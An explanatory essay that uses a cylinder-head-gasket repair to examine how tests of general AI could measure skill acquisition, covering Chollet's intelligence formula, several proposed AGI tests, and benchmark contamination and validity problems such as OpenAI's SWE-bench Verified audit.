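# Could a General AI System Learn to Repair a Car Engine from a Manual? Testing Whether AI Acquires New Skills as People Do

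## The engine job and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across the whole range of mental work. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Some proposals would test learning by giving a system a kind of task it could not do before, along with the means by which a person would learn it, and measuring how far the system gets. Car repair is a useful example because people with no experience of engines sometimes repair one over a weekend with a manual and some tools, and the same people go on to learn unrelated skills such as bookkeeping or Portuguese.

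### A misfire on cylinder 3

A car engine burns fuel inside cylinders, often four of them. In each cylinder, a piston squeezes a mixture of air and fuel, a spark plug lights it, and the expanding gas drives the piston back down. When a cylinder misfires, its mixture fails to burn properly, the engine shakes, and a warning light comes on.

The repair starts with a fault code stored in the engine's computer. By convention, P0300 means misfires at random or on several cylinders, while P0301, P0302 and so on each identify a single cylinder. If the code is P0303, the mechanic knows the misfire is in cylinder 3 but not what caused it. A Cadillac bulletin for the CT6 lists a fuel injector (the valve that sprays in the fuel), an electrical fault and lost compression as possible causes of this family of codes.

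The next step in Volkswagen's flow chart *Gasoline Engine Misfire Diagnosis* is a cheap test. The technician moves cylinder 3's ignition coil, which produces the high voltage for the spark, to one cylinder and its spark plug to another, then checks again for misfires. If the coil is now on cylinder 1 and the plug is in cylinder 2, a new code P0301 points to the coil and P0302 to the plug. If the misfire stays on cylinder 3, both parts are probably good and the fault is elsewhere.

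For a compression test, the technician screws a pressure gauge into the spark plug hole and turns the engine over with the starter motor. A low reading means the cylinder isn't holding the gas it compresses. A leak-down test shows where the gas escapes. With the piston at the top of its stroke and the valves shut, the technician feeds in compressed air (Volkswagen specifies 100 pounds per square inch, about seven times atmospheric pressure) and measures how fast the cylinder loses it. Nissan & Infiniti Tech News' *Nissan and Infiniti Head Gasket Replacement* (2008) rates this test as more informative than a compression test because the technician can listen for escaping air and look for bubbles. A hiss at the tailpipe suggests a leaking exhaust valve. Bubbles in the coolant suggest a leak at the head gasket, the thin sheet that seals the joint between the engine block, which holds the cylinders,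 and the cylinder head, which covers the top of them.

Volkswagen's chart has no branch for the bubbles. It leads from air at the tailpipe or intake to the valves, and from air in the crankcase (the space below the pistons) to the piston rings, piston or cylinder wall. A technician who sees bubbles has to reason from how the engine is built. The compression test, one step earlier, can also mislead. According to the trade magazine article *Diagnosing an engine misfire*, from Vehicle Service Pros, coolant that seeps past a failed gasket while the engine stands can cause a misfire, sometimes without affecting compression. A technician who got a normal compression reading and followed the chart on to the wiring and the injector could miss the real fault.

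American Honda's *Warranty Extension* (2026), a 23-page bulletin on failing head gaskets in recent CR-V cars, describes another way to reach the same conclusion. The technician warms the engine, makes sure the cooling system holds at least 18 pounds per square inch, and removes the spark plugs. The technician then uses a borescope, a camera on a thin probe, to look through each hole for coolant entering at the joint.

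The engine has to cool to room temperature before the technician removes the head, because a hot head may warp once the block no longer supports it. Honda tells the technician to loosen the head bolts a third of a turn at a time, in a set order, also to prevent warping. The technician then cleans the mating surfaces of the head and block by hand, since power tools can damage them, and measures them for flatness. If both are flat, a new gasket is enough. A warped head needs replacing, a warped block requires a new lower half of the engine, and sometimes the car needs both.

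After fitting the new gasket, the technician tightens the bolts to a torque (turning force) of 30 newton-metres in the order shown in a drawing, then repeats the sequence to make sure. The technician then turns each bolt a further 165 degrees if it is new, or 140 if it is reused. Honda requires any bolt turned too far to be removed and inspected, and forbids simply turning it back. After that the technician refills the oil and coolant, resets the engine computer, restarts the engine and checks that the misfire is gone and does not return. Honda allots 11.4 hours of labour for all this.

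### What the work demands and what manuals leave out

Virginia VIEW's *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*, a careers guide, scores deductive reasoning and manual dexterity at 72 for this occupation. It scores inductive reasoning, finger dexterity and "problem sensitivity" (the ability to tell that something is wrong, whether or not one can fix it) at 68.75. The misfire job requires all of these abilities and a few others.

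| Ability | Where the misfire job needs it | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text and diagrams | Fault codes, the bolt-order drawing, the two tightening angles | Turning a reused bolt 165 degrees |
| Matching the page to the object | Finding cylinder 3 on a real and dirty engine | The right test on the wrong cylinder |
| Diagnosing | Choosing the next test, interpreting the bubbles | New coils and injectors for a car with a leaking gasket |
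| Handling parts | Lifting the head, cleaning the joint, turning the wrench | A gouged sealing surface |
| Noticing that something went wrong | A bolt that creaks as it tightens | A leak that returns a week later |
| Remembering for next time | The next engine with the same fault | A second repair as slow as the first |

A manual supplies only part of what the job requires. Honda addresses its bulletin to "skilled technicians" with the proper tools and training, and warns do-it-yourselfers against attempting the procedure. The instructions for removing the head first refer the technician to twelve steps in a separate document. Replacing the head gasket is therefore one of the harder repairs an amateur might try, and anyone working from the bulletin alone would need a good deal of knowledge and skill that it doesn't supply.

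Some of what a manual leaves out is hard to write down. *Robert M. Pirsig on "Stuckness"* (Beattie, 2017) reproduces a well-known passage by the novelist Robert Pirsig about a screw that sticks on a motorcycle's side cover, where the manual's only instruction is "Remove side cover plate". A seized bolt, meaning one that corrosion has locked in its thread, has a distinct feel through the wrench, and a mechanic learns to sense when it is about to snap. Subaru's engineers tried to describe a similar kind of feel in *Cylinder Head Bolt Torqueing Sequence* (2018), a 19-step procedure. Technicians must clean and oil the bolts again if they click, creak or squeak, or "don't feel like they are tightening smoothly", an instruction that helps someone who already knows how a smooth bolt feels.

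Matthew Crawford, who left a think tank to open a motorcycle repair shop, made the broader case in his *New Atlantis* essay "Shop Class as Soulcraft". He wrote that a mechanic builds up a "library of sounds and smells and feels" and judges the likely causes before taking anything apart. His best example is the cover screws on 1970s Hondas, which are always stripped and corroded. Checking one suspect part may mean drilling out ten of them and risking damage to the engine case, so a sensible mechanic may test a less likely cause first. He complained that factory manuals recommend eliminating causes systematically but never account for such risks. Crawford worked on old machines whose weaknesses mechanics knew mostly by word of mouth. The gap between manual and practice is presumably narrower for a recent car with a detailed bulletin, though corroded screws cause much the same trouble on both.

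### Three questions about one repair

Discussions of AI and skilled work often treat three questions as one: whether a system can do the job, whether it can learn the job from the manual, and whether it can also learn quite different jobs. The answers can differ. A workshop robot whose engineers had programmed every movement for the CR-V would do the job without having learned it. A system might work out a correct repair plan from an unfamiliar manual but be unable to hold a wrench. A system that mastered engines from manuals could still be very bad at learning bookkeeping from a textbook, in which case its ability to learn would not be general.

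Skill acquisition means going from being unable to do a kind of task to doing it reliably, through instruction, practice or both. A test of whether a system has acquired a skill from the manual therefore needs to include an attempt before the system sees the manual, to show that it couldn't already do the repair. The test also needs to cover more than one engine, since the skill applies to a kind of task, and to require repeated success, since the skill must be reliable. A system that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of getting three repairs right in a row.

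Following instructions is also different from acquiring a skill. Lapolla (2026), in *AI can help the automotive technician shortage with learning*, makes this distinction for human trainees who would use an AI assistant to learn the leak-down test. He concedes that following prompts can resemble competence without producing it, so trainees should have to explain why they chose a test and what its result means. Lapolla runs a repair business that is developing AI-assisted diagnostics, so he has an interest in the training scheme he proposes, but this concession goes against that interest. His point applies equally to a machine that reads out each step correctly.

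How impressive the learning is depends on the learner's prior knowledge, which is whatever the learner brings to the test. A person's prior knowledge might include experience mending bicycles, while an AI system's includes everything in its training data, which may contain thousands of repair manuals, perhaps including the one used in the test.

Transfer is the effect of having learned one task on learning or doing a different one. A mechanic who has replaced a head gasket on a Honda will probably find the leak on a Subaru sooner. But transfer can also do harm, as when the mechanic uses Honda's simpler bolt-tightening routine on the Subaru out of habit. Subaru's procedure has the technician tighten the bolts in two stages, loosen them fully, tighten them again, and then tighten two groups of three bolts with separate angles. A system could also learn many jobs without transfer between them.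 For example, it could learn engines and Portuguese equally well with neither helping the other.

### How a language model learns

Most current claims about machines that learn from manuals concern language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model predicts how a piece of text continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights encode grammar and facts, including a fair amount about cars.

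Developers then apply post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this term for both refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. Refinement normally changes the weights again, but using more computing power to answer does not change them.

The weights also stay the same in ordinary use, and only the input changes. The input, or context, holds the user's request, any documents supplied with it and the conversation so far. With Honda's bulletin in the input, a model can find the 140-degree figure for reused bolts and apply it. In a new conversation without the bulletin, the model won't have the figure unless it learned it in training or other software saved it.

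Context learning is using new information placed in a model's input to do a task, with the weights unchanged. The term comes from *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose examples include product manuals. *CL-bench* distinguishes it from the older "in-context learning", in which a few worked examples in the input show the model what form an answer should take. Translating a fault code into plain English after seeing three others translated would be in-context learning. Working out from an unfamiliar 23-page procedure what to do about an overtightened bolt would be context learning. The difference between the two is one of degree.

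That may count as learning under the definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. It defines learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or understanding "through experience, study, or instruction". Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and hold that a robust system should also retain what it learns over time. They class retention as memory, so a system that learned the bolt order on Monday and lost it by Friday has failed at memory, not learning. They also judge a system by what it accomplishes, however it does so. A model that keeps notes in a file and rereads them before each engine could therefore qualify, provided its later repairs improve. Someone who thinks a real mechanic should not need the notes will find this too generous.

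### Benchmarks, harnesses and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark built from the misfire job might contain fifty engines with known faults, or fifty written questions about engines, which would cost far less. The two would measure very different things, although journalists could describe either as a test of car repair.

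A model on its own only turns input into output. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. For the misfire job, the harness would pass along camera images and gauge readings, record the tests already done, and send commands to a robot arm or instructions to a human helper. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls this an agent harness and distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records each attempt and grades it. Below, "harness" without a qualifier means the agent harness.

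The harness can do part of the task for the model. If its programmers had already turned Honda's bulletin into a checklist with the correct angle filled in for each bolt, they would deserve as much credit for a success as the model. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, as long as the human participants get the same tools. They recommend this partly because companies often do not disclose how the components fit together and partly because people will use the whole system.

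Those participants supply the human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work from the same instructions as the machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Honda's 11.4 hours is not a human baseline by that standard. It is the labour time that Honda attaches to a warranty claim, assuming trained technicians, and the bulletin does not show whether Honda timed anyone or, if so, how many people.

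## Why learning new skills is proposed as the test of human-level AI

Every working mechanic had to learn the trade, so we can infer from a good repair that the mechanic is able to learn. The same inference is unsafe for a machine, which may have acquired its skill in some other way. This is the main reason some researchers want to test learning itself. The idea of a machine that learns as people do is about as old as AI research, but it began as advice on how to build such a machine and only later became a proposal for how to test one.

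### From the child machine to the employable machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing also suggested that researchers write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to imitate an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that a programmer could easily reproduce it, and he assumed that teaching the program would take roughly as much work as teaching a child. This proposal did not change the conversation test, which a machine could in principle pass without having learned anything since its makers switched it on.

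For several decades, most of the field focused on making machines perform particular tasks rather than learn new ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often left out learning altogether. A minority disagreed, including the computer scientist Richard Friedberg, whom Chollet quotes. Friedberg wrote in 1958 that anyone who wants a machine to "practice a profession" must either describe the profession so exactly that a programmer can tell the machine what to do at each point, or build a machine that can manage without such exact instructions. Honda's bulletin, which still relies on a skilled technician, suggests how hard it would be to describe car repair that exactly.

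In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, claimed that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He argued that researchers should develop "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs humans perform, rather than build a special machine for each one. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reproduces the central passage. In a set of lecture slides, Nilsson listed an "Employment" Test beside the Turing test, with sample jobs that included housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer.

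Nilsson's proposal combines an employment standard with a preference about how systems are designed. A company could meet the standard with a thousand separately engineered machines, even if none of them had ever learned anything. Adams and colleagues, whose article grew out of a 2009 workshop on AGI, come closer to requiring learning. Their first requirement is that a system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Their example of a system that falls short is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To apply its technology to insurance, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to operating on a person's brain before each new type of task. They would allow a system to change its own structure as it learns, as long as no programmer makes the changes.

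### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, developed a detailed argument and a formula for the learning view. He starts from the premise that developers can make a system skilled at a task either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. IBM built chess knowledge into Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The company OpenAI trained Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and Five went on to beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI opening Five to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Five could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

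Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores each situation it has met with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program copies the action from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, as for any video game, such a table could reach any level of play its makers wanted, but it would get no better at handling situations unlike its stored examples. The equivalent for car repair would be a giant file of symptoms and fixes, which would work very well for engines similar to those in the file but fail for one unlike any of them.

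Chollet therefore argues that skill at a task does not by itself show intelligence. This is hard to accept because in people it usually does. A strong chess player must have learned the game, and a person who can learn chess could have learned many other things. Chollet traces the mistake of assuming the same about machines to the 1970s, when the psychologist Allen Newell expected chess to require planning, search and several kinds of learning. People do use those abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue used a shortcut from which researchers learned little about them. Chollet makes the same point with an engineer who studies an IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it. The program gets the right answers by relying entirely on the engineer's intelligence.

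Chollet accepts that performance on a task is sometimes the right measure. If a workshop owner wants a machine only to replace head gaskets on CR-Vs, it doesn't matter how the machine acquired the skill. It does matter if the machine will meet situations that its makers did not plan for, or if someone cites the gasket work as a sign of general ability. A developer may well be able to buy enough data to cover nearly every engine on the road. That is compatible with Chollet's argument, because the machine's success with engines would still give no reason to expect that it could learn bookkeeping.

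He concludes that a test should measure skill relative to the knowledge and practice the system needed to acquire it. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled.

### The formula and a worked example

With its bookkeeping stripped away, Chollet's formula gives the intelligence of a system as the average, over all the tasks in some chosen range, of

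ω × θ × G ÷ (P + E)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the engine job |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Value that the tester places on the task | High for useful repairs, zero for tasks nobody cares about |
| θ | Level of skill that counts as having solved the task | Nine successful repairs in ten |
| G | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor success in practice accounts for | Large if the test engines have faults unlike those in practice |
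| P | Priors: the share of the solution already present in the system at the start | What the system knew about engines beforehand |
| E | Experience: relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while training | What the manual and the practice repairs provide |

The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability and counts only those that bring the system up to the standard, θ. A system that reaches θ in half its attempts therefore gets roughly half the credit.

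Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the "solution" of a task is the shortest program that performs at level θ. Suppose the solution for some family of engine repairs is 1,000 units long, and someone who already had the untrained system would need only 800 more units to write it down. The system then started with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2. If 500 units are still missing given the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice engines, G is 0.5.

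Experience is a running total of how much an ideal learner could have learned about the solution from the new data at each step of training. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does repeated data that the learner has already absorbed. Data that the learner failed to absorb counts again when it is repeated, so a slow learner's total can go above 1.

Two invented systems, Wren and Heron, both start with P at 0.2 and face the same test, with G at 0.5. Both end up repairing nine engines in ten, so θ is 0.9. In this example, ω is 1 and each practice repair offers 0.05 of useful information that the system has not yet absorbed. Wren is ready after 6 practice repairs, so its E is 0.3. Heron has to go over the same faults repeatedly and is ready after 46, so its E is 2.3.

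Wren: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9

Heron: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.18

A customer could not tell the two systems apart, yet Wren scores five times as high. The other system practiced nearly eight times as much, but the gap in scores is smaller because the denominator also includes the knowledge both systems started with.

A third system, Magpie, contains the whole solution before the test starts. Its P is 1 and its E is 0. Nothing about the solution remains to be explained, so G and the score are both 0. Chollet intends this result because a system that can already do the task has shown no learning, however well it performs. Wren also scores 0 if the tester carelessly chooses test engines that the simplest program for the practice engines can handle, because G is then 0 for every system.

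The numbers here are invented because nobody can compute the formula for a real system or person. It depends on the length of the shortest program that does a job, and no general method exists for finding that length. Chollet mentions using a computable approximation, and he does not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. I would treat the formula as a list of what a tester has to control, with an argument for including each item.

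<br>

He draws practical rules from it. A fair comparison needs a range of tasks that both parties can learn and a fixed level of skill that both can reach. Both must also start with similar prior knowledge, because he thinks measuring it in full is impractical. He built his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to fit these rules. Its puzzles use coloured grids and assume only what developmental psychologists think people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and agents pursue goals, along with some elementary counting and geometry.

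ARC therefore excludes language. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, explains that written English would put people who do not know it at a disadvantage, along with any system not trained on large amounts of text. Chollet's requirements for a fair test rule out a repair manual, even though his definition covers learning from one. Anyone who sets the engine test has to accept that both the person and the machine start with a great deal of acquired knowledge, and has to find another way to allow for it.

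Chollet's formula measures intelligence but sets no threshold for human-level AI. ARC Prize sets one by defining AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." It expects such a system to adapt to new problems that its developers did not anticipate. It rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, calling that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. The popular definition is close to Nilsson's employment standard without the part about being educable. ARC Prize's definition leaves some questions open, notably which humans to use for comparison and whether their years of schooling count as experience. Puzzles that need no schooling avoid most of this difficulty, but it remains in a test of engine repair.

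### Tests built on jobs, kitchens and instruction sheets

Other proposals start from a practical task and test learning only through that task, if at all. One is the Turing-AGI Test, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate and does not reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls with ongoing feedback.

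Ng's test does not require a machine to learn, although a judge could design it to. The training period is part of his example, not part of the rules. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, so one that already knew call-centre work completely could ignore the training and pass. To test learning, the judge would have to invent a job that no candidate could already know, or check beforehand that the candidate couldn't do it. Ng proposed the test for other reasons. He thinks that companies announcing AGI have lowered the bar, and that developers end up tuning their models to any set of questions fixed in advance. Letting the judge choose the test is a reasonable remedy for the tuning, but two judges may set tests of very different difficulty.

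The coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *AI*, a Foresight Institute article, presents the test as shorthand for the complexity and adaptability that ordinary work demands. According to the article, no robot of the time could come close to passing it. The machine gets no instructions, so it must already know how people make coffee and adapt that knowledge to the cupboards and appliances it finds. The test therefore measures whether a machine can adapt an existing skill, as a mechanic must when facing an unfamiliar engine bay, rather than whether it can learn a new one.

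Two other criteria do involve written instructions. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. Among other conditions, the system must be able to assemble a large scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asks when a machine will be able to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware.

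The model car is the closest of these proposals in form to the engine job, but the LEGO milestone is harder to meet by preparation alone. A developer could train a robot on one car kit for months, whereas "any LEGO set" includes sets the developer has never seen. Both criteria test whether a system can follow instructions with its hands, but neither requires a failed attempt before the system sees the instructions, or any improvement on the next kit. Researchers disagree about whether manual skill should count towards general intelligence.

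### An educated adult as the yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores systems with the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people. The framework follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI. The framework leaves out motor skills, touch and specialised know-how that has economic value, so an AI would earn no points directly for turning a wrench or knowing Honda's torque figures.

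Hendrycks and colleagues do include reading a manual, as the example for an item worth 1%. The examiner gives the system an excerpt from a product manual and asks how long the battery warranty lasts. The item tests comprehension of whole documents, and they suggest that a score above 55% on a benchmark of questions about long texts, together with a very low rate of invented statements, indicates proficiency. Finding a warranty period is much easier than working out from a procedure what to do about an overtightened bolt.

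Storing new memories counts for much more, at 10%. One of those ten points is for procedures. The examiner teaches the system a new routine of several steps, such as a way to clean up a type of dataset, then checks whether it can carry out the routine on request after a week's worth of other experience. This check must take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Another 1%, under reasoning, is for a card-sorting task in which the system must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", then drop the rule when it changes without warning.

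Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. GPT-5 earned every available point for reading comprehension, but both models got 0% for storing new memories, and GPT-5 also got 0% for the card-sorting item. These scores date from October 2025 and do not cover later models, but they show how a model could read a manual well and still fail to learn from it as an apprentice would. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often cover up the memory problem with a workaround, putting very long documents into a model's input. Burnell and colleagues, who judge a system by what it accomplishes, would presumably be more willing to let a system use a notebook.

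Under these weights, a system that failed on document reading, taught procedures and card sorting, the three items closest to learning a trade from a book, would lose only three points out of a hundred. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem, since the system would still fall short of 100% and they advise people to report the whole profile as well as the total. They warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also say that their equal weighting is only one of many reasonable choices. Still, the total is not much use for judging whether a system can learn a procedure, because failing to do so barely lowers it.

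Like Chollet's, the framework uses human beings as the reference and calls for new questions in case developers have trained a model on the old ones. But the two treat a system's existing knowledge differently. In this framework, general knowledge and mathematics make up a fifth of the total score, and a system gets those points however much training data its developers used.

### Fast specialists

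Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether human-level generality makes sense as a goal. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They argue that people are not general at all. Evolution equipped humans for a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general because they cannot see which abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is weak next to chess programs that are no longer hard to write.

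Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but it proves less than they suggest. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, but not that people are bad at learning chess or engine repair from scratch, which is the ability the engine test measures.

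In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. They see no need for a single system to do everything, so they would have little objection to one that learned engine repair quickly but never learned bookkeeping. They expect that a machine that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would do each less well than a specialist.

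Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, and they agree with him on the main point, that a checklist of fixed skills misses what matters. They object to his wording when he says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. Their more practical objection is to his view that researchers should measure progress specifically against people. They think human performance may be a useful reference early on but is irrelevant for systems meant to surpass it.

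Their measure needs more work before anyone could use it, because they do not say what makes a task useful or set a unit for speed. Measuring speed in hours, practice repairs or computing power would give different rankings, and counting hours would favour whoever owned the fastest machines. Chollet mentions time as one of several kinds of efficiency a tester might care about, but he puts information first.

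### A system that already knows engines

Each of these views would treat Magpie, the invented system that could already do the repairs, in a different way. Chollet's formula gives it zero for engines. Hendrycks and colleagues would ignore its engine knowledge as specialised and score it on the ten abilities, where other prior knowledge could earn it many points. Goldfeder and colleagues would have no learning to time, because Magpie already has the skill. Under Ng's rules, it could pass if the judge happened to choose diagnosing an engine by video call as the task.

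The disagreement is sharper for an engine of an unfamiliar design that neither Magpie nor Wren can yet repair. Suppose Magpie's knowledge of other engines supplies nine-tenths of the solution, so P is 0.9, and it needs one practice repair, so E is 0.05. Suppose G is also 0.05, because little remains to work out. Wren again starts with P at 0.2 and needs six practice repairs. Both then succeed in nine repairs out of ten.

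Magpie: 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05) = about 0.047

Wren: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9

Magpie wins easily on speed, learning six times as fast as Wren when counted in practice repairs. Goldfeder and colleagues would not object to how it did so, since they recommend giving systems a lot of general knowledge so that they can adapt quickly. On Chollet's formula, Wren scores 19 times higher because Magpie had so little left to learn. Magpie is the better choice for a garage owner. There is slightly more reason to expect Wren to learn bookkeeping faster, but only slightly, because both results come from a single trade.

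## Why a high score on a narrow benchmark does not settle the question

Mechanics in many countries can earn a certificate by passing a written exam, often a multiple-choice one. The certificate shows an employer that the holder knows a good deal about cars, but the employer will also assume things the exam never tested, such as that the holder can recognise a fuel injector by sight and could get used to next year's engines. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that tests for jobs take many abilities for granted in this way, even understanding an order from the boss. This is fairly safe with people. Nobody has time to memorise the answer to every possible question, so a candidate who passes has probably understood the material.

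The assumptions are much less safe for a language model whose training data includes old exam papers and repair forums. That data may contain most published questions, along with their answers and long arguments about them. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) compares this with preparing for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The organisation that runs the SAT says that twenty hours of practice add 115 points to a person's score, and a language model has had far more practice material than anyone could memorise in that time. The model's pass is therefore weak evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar trade.

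The exam is a narrow benchmark, a fixed set of tasks of one known kind, scored on performance rather than learning. A high score can mislead if the model saw the tasks in training (contamination), if the tasks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure (weak construct validity), or if the model can answer questions about a job it could not do.

### Contamination and the audit of SWE-bench Verified

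SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 public software projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own fix, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of their models' programming ability.

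OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. To check for contamination, it used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some of the problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's model produced details of both the statement and the fix, including line numbers.

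OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

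Bad tests lower the score, and contamination raises it. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score around 84%, not far above the record at the time. Contamination can also help a model pass a bad test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that a later version of the software added the setting. A good programmer who had never seen the later version would probably have failed the tests.

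OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to scores, and the questioning showed only that each model remembered some problems. Still, the recited fixes are hard to explain unless the models had seen them in training. OpenAI was also criticising a benchmark it had built itself, and it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it.

An engine benchmark would have the same problem if its makers drew the questions from published manuals. A model trained on Honda's bulletin could give the 140-degree figure for reused bolts without reading the copy provided. CL-bench includes controls against contamination for this reason.

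### Whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to language-model benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 benchmarks, mostly with keywords and an AI filter, and 29 experts then reviewed those benchmarks.

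Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that researchers disagree about. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a model's lead was due to chance. About a third compared the models with people.

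The review's sample stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. One expert did the main reading of most papers, and where two reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but they would have to be far off to change the overall conclusion.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to show how a sound benchmark can be used to support a claim it does not justify. They consider it a generally valid test of school arithmetic, but its makers also offered it as a probe of "informal reasoning ability", which is a larger claim. Models have also done significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data.

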